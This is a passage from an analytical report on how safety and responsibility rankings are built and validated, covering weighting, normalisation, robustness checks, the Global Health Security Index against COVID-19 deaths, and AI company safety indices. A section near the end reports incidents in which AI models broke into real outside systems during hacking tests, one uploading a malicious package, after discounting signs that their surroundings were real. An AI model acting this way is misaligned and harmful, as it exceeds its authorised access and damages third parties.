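| Harm per mile or per use | Comparing the care of large and small operators | Total harm |
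| Insurance premium | Frequent losses that insurers can pay in full | The limit of the policy |

If a ranking can include only one measure of harm, it should usually be a physical one. A count of deaths is incomplete, but readers can see what it leaves out, while a dollar total can include a hidden judgement about whose life is worth more. Companies can cheat on physical measurements, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, but inspectors can repeat them.

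## Combining the indicators into one rank

After choosing the indicators and their units, an index maker has to put them on one scale, decide how much each should count, and combine them. The OECD handbook describes more than a dozen methods for doing this but doesn't recommend one for every case, because weights are "essentially value judgements" even when a statistical procedure produces them.

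### Putting the indicators on one scale

The usual method is min-max normalisation, the formula used earlier for the invented company, which sets the worst value at 0 and the best at 100. Many index makers take the worst and best values from their own data, so every score depends on who else is in the index. Suppose three AI companies use 2%, 4% and 6% of their computing power for safety. They score 0, 50 and 100. If a fourth company with 20% joins the index, the first three score 0, 11 and 22, so the indicator hardly separates them any more, although none of them has changed anything.

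Normalising scores against fixed bounds is usually better for a responsibility ranking than normalising against the worst and best performers, because each score then depends only on the conduct of the country or company being scored. However, someone has to decide what deserves full marks. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that uses both approaches. A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy indicator, and its normalised score is its share of the 22. For statistics from outside sources, the worst and best of the 135 countries set the bounds.

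Min-max normalisation also gives equal steps equal value. A company that raises the share of its staff working on safety from 0% to 1% gains as many points as one that goes from 9% to 10%, even though the first few safety staff probably make more difference.

### What an average lets a country trade

The simplest way to combine the normalised values is the weighted arithmetic mean, in which *x* stands for a value and *w* for its weight, and the weights add up to 1:

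score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With this formula, a strength can make up for any weakness at a fixed rate. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, policy has 60% of the weight within each dimension, civil society 10% and enabling conditions 30%. A country that loses 10 points on policy can therefore recover with 20 points on enabling conditions or 60 on civil society. The weights work as exchange rates, as the OECD handbook points out, although the people who set them usually think of them as measures of importance.

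The weighted geometric mean multiplies the values, with the weights as powers:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The geometric mean also lets a high score make up for a low one, but in proportion. With equal weights, doubling one value offsets halving another. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Their arithmetic means are both 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while the second country gains only 4% by raising a 6 to 7. A government that wants a better rank therefore has more reason to work on its weakest area.

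The geometric mean is attractive for dangerous technologies, since excellent staff vetting doesn't make up for an unlocked store of plutonium. But a zero on any one indicator makes the whole score zero.

The penalty in the Global Index on Responsible AI also limits how far strong results in one area can make up for bad ones in another. One documented government use of an unacceptable-risk system multiplies a country's final score by 0.96, and four or more multiply it by 0.90. The penalty applies to 35 countries. It is mild, because a country with 80 points loses at most 8, and a fifth case would not lower its score further.

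### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 AI Safety Index is a good test of these choices, because the Future of Life Institute publishes a letter grade for each company in each domain. The grades of the three companies in the middle of the ranking are close but differ in pattern:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D− |
| Current harms | C− | C− | F |
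| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D |

On the institute's scale, a C− is worth 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D− 0.7 and an F nothing. Converting all the letters back into numbers gives these results:

| Company | Published score | Mean of six letters | Mean without current harms | Geometric mean of six letters |
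|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 |

A reader who cares only about catastrophes might well leave out the current harms domain, since much of it concerns everyday matters such as privacy. Leaving it out moves xAI from seventh to fifth. If the domain's weight instead falls from a sixth to a tenth, and the other domains share the difference equally, xAI passes only Z.ai. It also passes Alibaba if the weight falls to about 3%.

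Under a geometric mean, every company from Meta down scores zero because of its F in existential safety. Meta then ties with Mistral, which failed five of the six domains. The zeros are useless for ranking these six companies, though they could be defended as a judgement that none has an acceptable plan for controlling very powerful AI. A common fix is to add a constant to every grade before multiplying and subtract it at the end. With a constant of 1, Meta scores 0.96, Alibaba 0.58, Z.ai 0.45 and xAI 0.38, which is the same order as under the arithmetic mean of the letter grades. The constant is arbitrary, though, and a larger one brings the result closer to the arithmetic mean.

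Another approach is to count the domains in which each company outscores each rival, regardless of the margin. By this method, xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one and ties with Alibaba at two each. Of these three companies, Z.ai is first in the published ranking, second by the mean of the letter grades and last in the head-to-head count.

The order at the top of the table depends much less on the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. No choice of weights can reverse that order as long as the calculation uses the letters. Meta also equals or beats xAI in every domain, so no weights can put xAI above Meta. The institute places OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, although both have a C+, so a ranking based almost entirely on that domain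 could put OpenAI first.

### How rounding can change the order

Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba's, even though none of its letter grades is higher and, on governance, it got an F and Alibaba got a D−. Based on the letter grades alone, Alibaba should lead by about 0.12.

Rounding can explain this. A domain score is an average of several reviewers' grades, so it usually falls between two letters, and the institute seems to round down. xAI's overall score of 0.65 becomes an F, although it is much closer to a D− than to zero. All nine published scores are also higher than the means of the letters, as expected if the letters were rounded down. An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, a far wider band than any other grade.

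Suppose Z.ai's exact score on governance was 0.65 and Alibaba's was 0.75. They would be 0.10 apart, although their letter grades, F and D−, suggest a gap of 0.7. Suppose also that on risk assessment, where both have an F, Z.ai scored 0.56 and Alibaba 0.40. If they were equal in the other four domains, Z.ai would be 0.06 ahead in total, or 0.01 ahead when averaged over all six domains.

The same problem affects the results without current harms. If the institute rounds every domain grade down, the published overall scores imply a range for each company's exact average. Over the remaining five domains, that range is about 0.63 to 0.79 for xAI, 0.65 to 0.72 for Z.ai, and 0.64 to 0.71 for Alibaba. So xAI would probably still rise, but the published figures can't prove it. They also don't prove that the geometric means are zero, because an F may stand for an average of 0.5. The institute could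 settle these questions by publishing the domain scores to two decimal places, which would not reveal any reviewer's grades.

### Choosing weights

The OECD handbook applies five weighting methods to the same data on the technological achievement of 23 countries. Finland comes first or joint first under all five, while Norway ranges from fifth to 16th. Norway does best under the "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each country the weights that suit it most. This method is too generous for a final ranking, since several countries can tie for first. But it is a good way to answer complaints about the weighting, because a government that ranks low even with its own ideal weights can't blame the weights.

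Most index makers use equal weights, often because they can't agree on anything else. But equal weights at one level usually produce unequal weights at another. The five dimensions of the Global Index on Responsible AI count equally but contain different numbers of indicators. A country's share of low-carbon electricity is one of two enabling conditions in its dimension, so it makes up 3% of the score before any penalty (0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 2). Policy on AI safety and security also makes up 3%, as one of four policy indicators in another dimension (0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 4), while cybersecurity makes up only 1.2%. Probably no one would choose these weights directly for a ranking of responsible AI. Index makers should therefore publish the final weight of every indicator.

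### Double counting

If two indicators measure the same thing, it gets the weight of both. The risk of this double counting is greatest when an index contains other indexes. One example is a recent scoring of AI "middle powers", places that have influence over AI but no developer of the most advanced models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) scored 19 of the 20 jurisdictions, all except the European Union, to check that their sample was varied. Scores ranged from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The scores don't measure responsibility, since high military spending, for example, raises them.

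The score is the average of six equally weighted groups of measures. One group, on democracy and AI governance, has up to seven components. Three of them are existing indexes of readiness for AI, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Oxford Insights and CORDA. If these three largely agree, readiness for AI makes up three-sevenths of the group, compared with one-seventh for having an AI regulator. AI laws may also count more than once, because they have their own component and the IMF's index also covers regulation.

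Schwab and colleagues prevented the most obvious case of double counting. A member of the European Union (EU) is subject to the EU's AI Act and may also have a national AI law, so the ranking counts only whichever earns more points. If the EU law is worth 8 points and a pending national one 4, the country gets 8. The same double counting can occur in any ranking of companies that gives credit for both a promise and a law requiring the same thing.

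Missing data can also distort the weights. Taiwan has scores in only four of the six groups, because the sources for the other two don't publish separate figures for it. One of the four is participation in international AI governance, where Taiwan scores zero, and this zero counts for a quarter of its total instead of a sixth. Taiwan ranks 13th with 5.07, but it would rank sixth with 6.76 if that group were left out too. The researchers kept the zero because Taiwan's exclusion from international bodies limits its influence. But the zero would be unfair in a responsibility ranking, since other governments are largely responsible for the exclusion.

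Index makers often look for double counting by checking which indicators rise and fall together. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* for the 2023 Global AI Index, the media company Tortoise's ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity. Research has the largest weight of the seven criteria, 26%, but it correlates closely with commercial ventures (0.86) and software development (0.85), where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers then kept Tortoise's weights but used a formula that discounts overlapping criteria. One version of the formula left the top four countries unchanged and swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany.

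However, two indicators can be highly correlated without double counting. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which have a correlation of 0.88. These could be two signs of one thing or two separate steps. Likewise, AI companies with a good safety framework may also tend to protect whistleblowers, but an index should count both because either could exist without the other. The better test is whether a single action, such as passing one law, would raise several indicators.

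### How firm a rank is

No set of weights is the correct one, so index makers should show how the ranking changes under different weights. Campello and colleagues recalculated the Global AI Index many times with random weights, then ranked the countries by how often each one beat each of the others. Compared with the official ranking, the United States and China stayed first and second, the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and Germany rose from eighth to fifth. About three in ten pairs of countries changed order. Moving just one percentage point of weight from "operating environment" to "infrastructure" was enough to swap Canada and South Korea.

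Completely random weights are a harsh test because they include many that nobody would defend, so the researchers also tried random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research always first and government strategy always last. The United Kingdom stayed fourth under these weights. This test is more useful to readers who accept Tortoise's priorities but not its exact percentages.

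The first test can be applied to the letter grades in the AI Safety Index by treating every possible set of weights for the six domains as equally likely. Meta then ranks above Alibaba 90% of the time, Alibaba above xAI 78%, and Z.ai above xAI only 60%. Meta's fourth place is therefore fairly secure, but the order of Z.ai and xAI depends heavily on the choice of weights.

Adeleke and colleagues report a broader check of the Global Index on Responsible AI, covering 47 versions of the calculation. Seven ways of normalising, three sets of weights and two kinds of average make 42 of them, and the other five rely on ranks or on comparing countries in pairs. Even among the versions most like the official one, only 33% of countries moved by five places or fewer, and 35% moved by more than ten. The published ranges for some countries are very wide:

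| Country | Official rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

The official ranking puts China 35 places above South Africa, but China is near the top of its range of ranks and South Africa is near the bottom of its range, and the two ranges overlap from 48th to 72nd. The choice of indicators matters much less. Removing the most influential one, low-carbon electricity, moves the 135 countries by 34 places in total, or about a quarter of a place each on average.

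Publishing these ranges is good practice, but they understate the uncertainty. They come from 15 versions of the index that all use an arithmetic mean, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Using a geometric mean changed the ranking more than any other choice, but Adeleke and colleagues exclude it because many countries still have zeros in such a new field, which makes the results unstable. That is a fair reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for the official score, but a weaker reason to leave the geometric mean out of the ranges, which are meant to show how much the method matters.

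Human reviewers add further uncertainty to a ranking. Suppose all seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index had graded governance, and one had raised Alibaba's grade from an F to a D−. Alibaba's governance score would have risen by 0.10 and its overall score by almost 0.02, which is probably enough to overtake Z.ai. Since reviewers graded only some of the domains, one grade may have a larger effect than this. The institute could recalculate the ranking without each reviewer in turn and publish each company's highest and lowest rank, while keeping the individual grades confidential.

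The simplest way to present this is in tiers, where companies too close to separate share a position. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI would share fifth to seventh place. The boundaries should fall where the gaps between scores are large. The institute's letter grades are already tiers, but their boundaries are fixed, so xAI with 0.65 gets the same F as Mistral with 0.33, although xAI's score is closer to Alibaba's 0.87.

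### Comparing one edition with the next

Adding an indicator can change a rank even if nobody's conduct has changed. Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, both in the current harms domain, which xAI failed. The institute can't subtract their effect, because its reviewers grade whole domains and not single indicators. But xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F, so it lost at least 2.1 points across the six domains. The new indicators could explain all of that loss only if xAI had previously had a C or better in current harms, so they probably explain at most part of it.

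Rubrics make it easier to compare editions. Rescoring earlier editions, as NTI does, is the best solution but requires old evidence on every new question. The Global Index on Responsible AI was reorganised so thoroughly between 2024 and 2026 that its makers advise against comparing overall scores. Instead, Adeleke and colleagues matched 14 of the 2026 indicators to earlier ones and compared only simple facts, such as whether a country has a policy on children's rights and whether it is binding. This shows less than a total score would, but readers can trust the direction of change.

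Normalisation causes a similar problem even when the indicators stay the same. If the worst and best values used as bounds come from each year's data, a country can improve and still lose points because others improved faster. The OECD handbook describes two ways to avoid this: keep the first year's bounds, in which case later scores may exceed 100, or take the bounds from all years together and recalculate the old scores whenever new data extend them. The handbook also says that keeping the weights fixed is justified when the aim is to follow a trend, but that they should change when the aim is to set priorities.

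An index maker who can't rescore old editions can at least score the new edition under both the old and new rules. Suppose a company scored 50 last year, and this year scores 55 under the old rules and 47 under the new ones. The company improved by 5 points, and the rule change lowered its score by 8. Without the 55, readers would see only a fall of 3 points.

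## Checking whether a high score goes with safer conduct

A ranking can keep the same order under every reasonable set of weights and still be wrong about who is safer. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers have three common ways to test it. They can ask experts whether the indicators cover the subject, check whether separate indexes rank the same countries or companies in a similar order, and see whether those with high scores later have better outcomes.

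The only way to compare a score with real harm is to wait for outcomes, and few rankings of dangerous technologies have had outcomes to compare with. The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scores countries on how well prepared they are for epidemics, is an exception. Its first edition came out in October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first COVID-19 cases.

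### The 2019 edition

NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security created the Global Health Security Index, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research. Its 140 questions, asked about each of 195 countries, are grouped into 34 indicators and six categories (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). The categories are prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. Like the category of the same name in NTI's nuclear index, the risk environment covers political and social conditions that a health ministry can't do much about.

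The main finding of the launch statement, GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), was that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100. The average was 40.2, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9.

The index did well on expert review by the usual standards. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries reviewed the framework, 110 researchers spent a year collecting and checking the data, and governments could validate the data on their own countries. But experts tend to approve a list that covers the dangers they already have in mind. When the panel reviewed the framework again in March 2023, three years into the pandemic, its recommendations led to 38 revisions.

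The index's scores also agreed with those from WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health threats. Ninety-six countries had taken part in the review, and Haider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores.

In data from before COVID-19, communicable diseases caused a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores, falling by 4.8% for each 10-point rise, according to PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand. This is weak support for the scores, because poor countries have more infectious disease for many reasons besides a lack of preparation.

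### Early studies of COVID-19 deaths

In the first results, Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on either assessment had more COVID-19 deaths per million people by 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation. After they accounted for other national characteristics, neither score was significantly related to deaths, but the age of the population was. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over went with a death rate about 10% higher.

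Countries' preparedness scores on the GHS Index explained very little of the difference in how soon they found their first COVID-19 case. The expected number of infected travellers from China explained more, but only 26 other countries had reported imported cases by 20 February 2020, so a single country could change the result a great deal. The expected number of travellers explained 63% of the variation in timing without Nepal, and 33% with it.

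*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores on the index, three found no relation and three found fewer deaths. These add up to 13 because one study found more deaths early in the pandemic and fewer after 2021.

The United States became the standard example of the failure. The GHS Index's makers replied in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that no country was fully prepared and that people had misunderstood the American score. This is a fair answer to anyone who took 83.5 to mean "safe", but a weaker defence of the rank, since the index had still placed the United States above 194 other countries.

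The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths. One possible reason is that the virus reached well-connected countries first, before preparation could make much difference. But the sample is small, and choosing a different month could reverse the result.

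### Why reported deaths misled

Countries that are better prepared for pandemics report their COVID-19 deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compares each country's reported deaths with an estimate of the true number. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After adjustment for income, a country with a 10% higher GHS Index score reported about an 11% higher share of its deaths.

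This bias is large enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and reports 75% of them, while a badly prepared one loses 3,000 per million and reports 9%. The official figures are then 750 and 270 deaths per million, so the badly prepared country appears to have lost about a third as many people as the other, when it actually lost three times as many.

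Researchers can reduce this problem by using excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That leaves the problem of age. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have more of them. A comparative mortality ratio corrects for this:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age groups at a reference country's death rates

Two hypothetical countries have 1.1 million people each. In the reference country, COVID-19 kills 0.05% of people under 65 and 1% of older people.

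| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| People aged 65 or over | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1,500 | 3,400 |
| Excess deaths | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Both countries have the same death rate, but A did twice as badly as its age structure would predict, and B did slightly better.

### Studies that correct for age and under-reporting

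Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used this ratio for 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, with the United States as the reference. They took excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, and scores from the 2021 edition of the index. Before the age correction, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. The correction changed it to −0.39.

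After adjustment for income per person, a score 5 points higher went with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37 lower). The world average was 1.79, so a 10-point difference would correspond to nearly a quarter of that average. The relation is useful but loose, since a correlation of −0.39 means that the score accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower mortality ratio.

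Of the index's six categories, the risk environment had by far the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.59. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, which was stronger than that of the whole index. Emergency planning had a correlation of −0.27, while exercises to practise the plans had one of −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. This is awkward for an index meant to encourage particular preparations, because a health ministry can write a plan much more easily than it can make the whole government effective.

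The result also depends on whose death estimates researchers use. When Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*, the relation with the overall score disappeared, and only the risk environment was still linked to fewer deaths. In countries with scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. The models use other facts about each country, and if those facts overlap with what the index measures, the models could create part of the correlation.

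Ledesma and colleagues think IHME's figures are less affected by under-reporting, which is plausible but hard to prove without the missing records. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, one of the index's makers. They published the results that were unfavorable to the index, so there's no sign that they hid anything, but independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

The 2024 study gives some further support. Among countries with the same income, a 10% higher score was associated with about 16% fewer COVID-19 deaths in the first 100 days, after corrections for under-reporting and age. But this study also relies on IHME's estimates and shares several authors with the earlier one.

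### Preparation or wealth?

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. They projected each country's earlier trend forward to estimate its expected deaths, then calculated how far actual deaths exceeded that number.

Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link faded from 2022. It was also weaker when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47. Much of the apparent benefit of preparation could therefore come from living in a rich, stable country.

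However, separating the groups also makes an effect harder to detect, because each group has fewer countries and a narrower range of scores. The countries with complete records are also mostly richer. So the study casts doubt on the claim that preparation saved lives among similar countries, but it doesn't show that preparation made no difference.

Grouping islands with other countries also hides some of the relation between scores and outcomes. In *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a researcher who took part in a study of islands reports that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in non-island countries. Many islands did well despite low scores because they could close their borders.

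The same post recommends that researchers look for flaws in their data or analysis when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. The early results deserved this scrutiny. But researchers who question only unwelcome results, and keep adjusting the analysis until they get the answer they expected, will confirm almost anything. They should choose the death estimates and the adjustments before they see the results, and check welcome results just as carefully.

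*Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) compared changes in childhood vaccination in countries with high and low scores, on the theory that a resilient health system keeps vaccinating children during a crisis. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of anything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography.

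Average vaccination coverage fell from 92.9% before the pandemic to about 92.5% in 2020–2022 in the 22 countries with scores of 57 or more, and from 86.3% to 83.0% in the other 169. The fall was about 2.9 percentage points smaller in the high-scoring group, but only an estimated 0.91 points smaller after adjustment for region and income group. Headley and colleagues chose the cutoff of 57 by trying successive scores until one showed a significant benefit, which makes a positive result more likely. Of the 22 countries, 19 were high-income and none were low- or lower-middle-income, so the result may not apply to poorer countries.

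| Study | Countries | Outcome | Relation with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Not restricted to one region | Reported deaths to July 2020 | More deaths, or none after adjustment |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Deaths per person to July 2021 | More deaths at first, fewer later |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 183 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | Fewer deaths with one of three sets of estimates |
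| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Recorded excess deaths, 2020–2024 | Fewer deaths in 2020–2021, mostly not significant within groups |
| Headley and colleagues | 191 | Childhood vaccination, 2020–2022 | Slightly smaller fall |

The later studies are better designed than the early ones. Under-reporting and young populations both make badly prepared countries look better than they were, so a study that ignores them is biased against the index. Jang and colleagues use the most reliable data on deaths, while Ledesma and colleagues cover the most countries and correct better for age. The best design would combine recorded deaths, a full age correction and comparisons among countries of similar wealth, but too many countries lack the necessary records.

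The early finding that preparation goes with more deaths was probably due to bad data. Preparation more likely goes with modestly fewer deaths, but it is still unclear how much of that comes from the preparations and how much from wealth and competent government.

### The latest edition

The most recent global edition is from 2021, according to the GHS Index website. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), a version for Africa, covers 54 countries with 190 questions. It scores each country but doesn't rank them, and its makers say that it measures capacities and can't predict how leaders will use them.

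Dropping the ranks was sensible because the order of countries was the most misleading part of the 2019 edition. The warning about prediction is also honest, but it doesn't excuse every failure. The makers want governments and donors to spend money on raising these scores, which is worthwhile only if the capacities being scored tend to save lives.

The average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026. Detection and reporting improved by 20 points, but the score for risk environment fell by 1.7. Risk environment had the strongest link with COVID-19 deaths, so the rise in the overall score may overstate how much safer people have become.

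### Whether rankings of AI companies agree

No one can test AI company rankings against an outcome like COVID-19 deaths, so the other two kinds of evidence matter more. Experts agree on part of what to count. Stelling and colleagues note that many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that had broad support in an earlier expert survey. But the Future of Life Institute gives a full domain to existential safety, which the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover. The institute believes that planning for such risks has become urgent, but an expert who disagreed would conclude that a sixth of the score measures the wrong thing.

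SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have only five companies in common. SaferAI's study dates from 2025, so the institute's winter 2025 edition is a closer match than the one from July 2026. The positions below count only the five companies:

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
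| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation between SaferAI and the winter edition is 0.7, but with only five companies, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The correlation with the July edition is 0.9, only because Meta and xAI changed places between the two editions.

The two assessments aren't independent either, since the institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence in one of the six domains. Their agreement on the top two companies is mildly reassuring, but it could also be because both give higher scores to the companies that publish the most. The GHS Index and the WHO evaluation also agreed closely, and neither predicted early COVID-19 deaths.

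Comparing two company indexes wouldn't reveal much even if they covered all the same companies, because there are so few. If the indexes have a correlation of 0.6 across nine companies, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. With twelve companies it runs from 0.04 to 0.87, and with 183 countries from 0.50 to 0.69. Nine companies might therefore be too few to show that AI Safety Index grades go with safer conduct, even if the relationship were strong.

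### The 2026 break-ins

Events soon after the July grades show how hard the grades are to check. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

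CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a case similar to Anthropic's. In September, *The Indian Express* reported another case, at Google, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had ranked first, third and fourth of nine in July. Confirmed break-ins would be a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company can have this kind of accident only if it tests its models' hacking abilities, and the public hears of it only if somebody notices and discloses it. The institute gives credit for both testing and disclosure. A ranking by confirmed break-ins would put all three companies below any that had confirmed none, possibly including companies that failed the index.

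That doesn't excuse the three companies. Connecting a test of hacking skills to the open internet is a serious mistake, and a careful company would have checked for it. Four incidents at one company also suggest that its precautions were weak, whatever its rivals were doing. But the index had given Anthropic only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring and controlling models inside the company. The break-ins are consistent with those low grades but are weak evidence about whether Anthropic deserved to rank above the others.

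A proper test would also need the date of each break-in, because a grade can predict only those that happened after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A company may disclose an incident long after it happens.

A November finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is more damaging to Anthropic's grade. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

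The institute, which assumes that official reports are true, had given Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company received in any domain. METR could find the understatement only because Anthropic acted responsibly by giving it access to internal data. A company that gives outsiders no access can't be corrected this way. An index that gives credit for accepting outside review, as NTI's does, could also add or subtract points based on what the reviewers find.

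### Why counting incidents misleads

Incident counts have the same flaw as the early counts of COVID-19 deaths, because the most careful organisations often have the most complete records. Consider two invented AI companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share the company notices | 90% | 20% |
| Share of those it reports | 100% | 50% |
| Public count | 18 | 6 |

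Company A looks three times as dangerous as Company B, although it had a third as many incidents. If a ranking took points off for each reported incident, A could improve its position by checking for incidents less carefully or reporting fewer of them.

The difference in user numbers makes the comparison worse. If A has 500 million users and B has 50 million, B has 30 times as many incidents per user as A. Dividing the public counts by users would rank them correctly but put B's rate at only about three times A's, because it doesn't correct for the missing reports.

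Researchers could correct for bad reporting of COVID-19 deaths because many countries record every death, whatever the cause. There is no comparable record of everything that goes wrong at AI companies. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents will help by giving competitors the same duty, but a company can't report what it fails to notice. The comparison would be fairer if one outside team spent equal time looking for failures at each company, with equal access. The number of failures found would then depend much less on each company's honesty or monitoring.

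### Disasters too rare to count

The harms that matter most in these rankings, such as a stolen nuclear weapon's worth of plutonium or an engineered pandemic, are so rare that even perfect reporting would give almost no data. Suppose an organisation has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of ten quiet years is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people is plainly unacceptable, yet an organisation running that risk would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without a disaster.

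A much more reckless organisation, with a 5% chance of disaster each year, would still get through ten years without one about 60% of the time. If an assessor starts out thinking that an organisation's yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, ten years without a disaster should raise the probability that it is 1% from 50% to only about 60%. Evidence of a bad safety culture, or one failed inspection, could easily outweigh that increase.

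Including more organisations adds only a little data. The 22 countries in NTI's main theft ranking provide 220 country-years of data in a decade. If each country had a 0.1% chance a year of losing enough material for a bomb, there would be about an 80% chance of no such loss in the decade. The record would therefore most likely look the same whether the ranking was excellent or worthless.

A single disaster wouldn't be enough to show which organisation was the most dangerous. Suppose eight AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a ninth has a 5% chance. The chance that the ninth causes the first disaster is only about 38%. The first disaster would more likely happen at one of the eight safer companies, and many people would conclude that a ranking that put the ninth last had been wrong.

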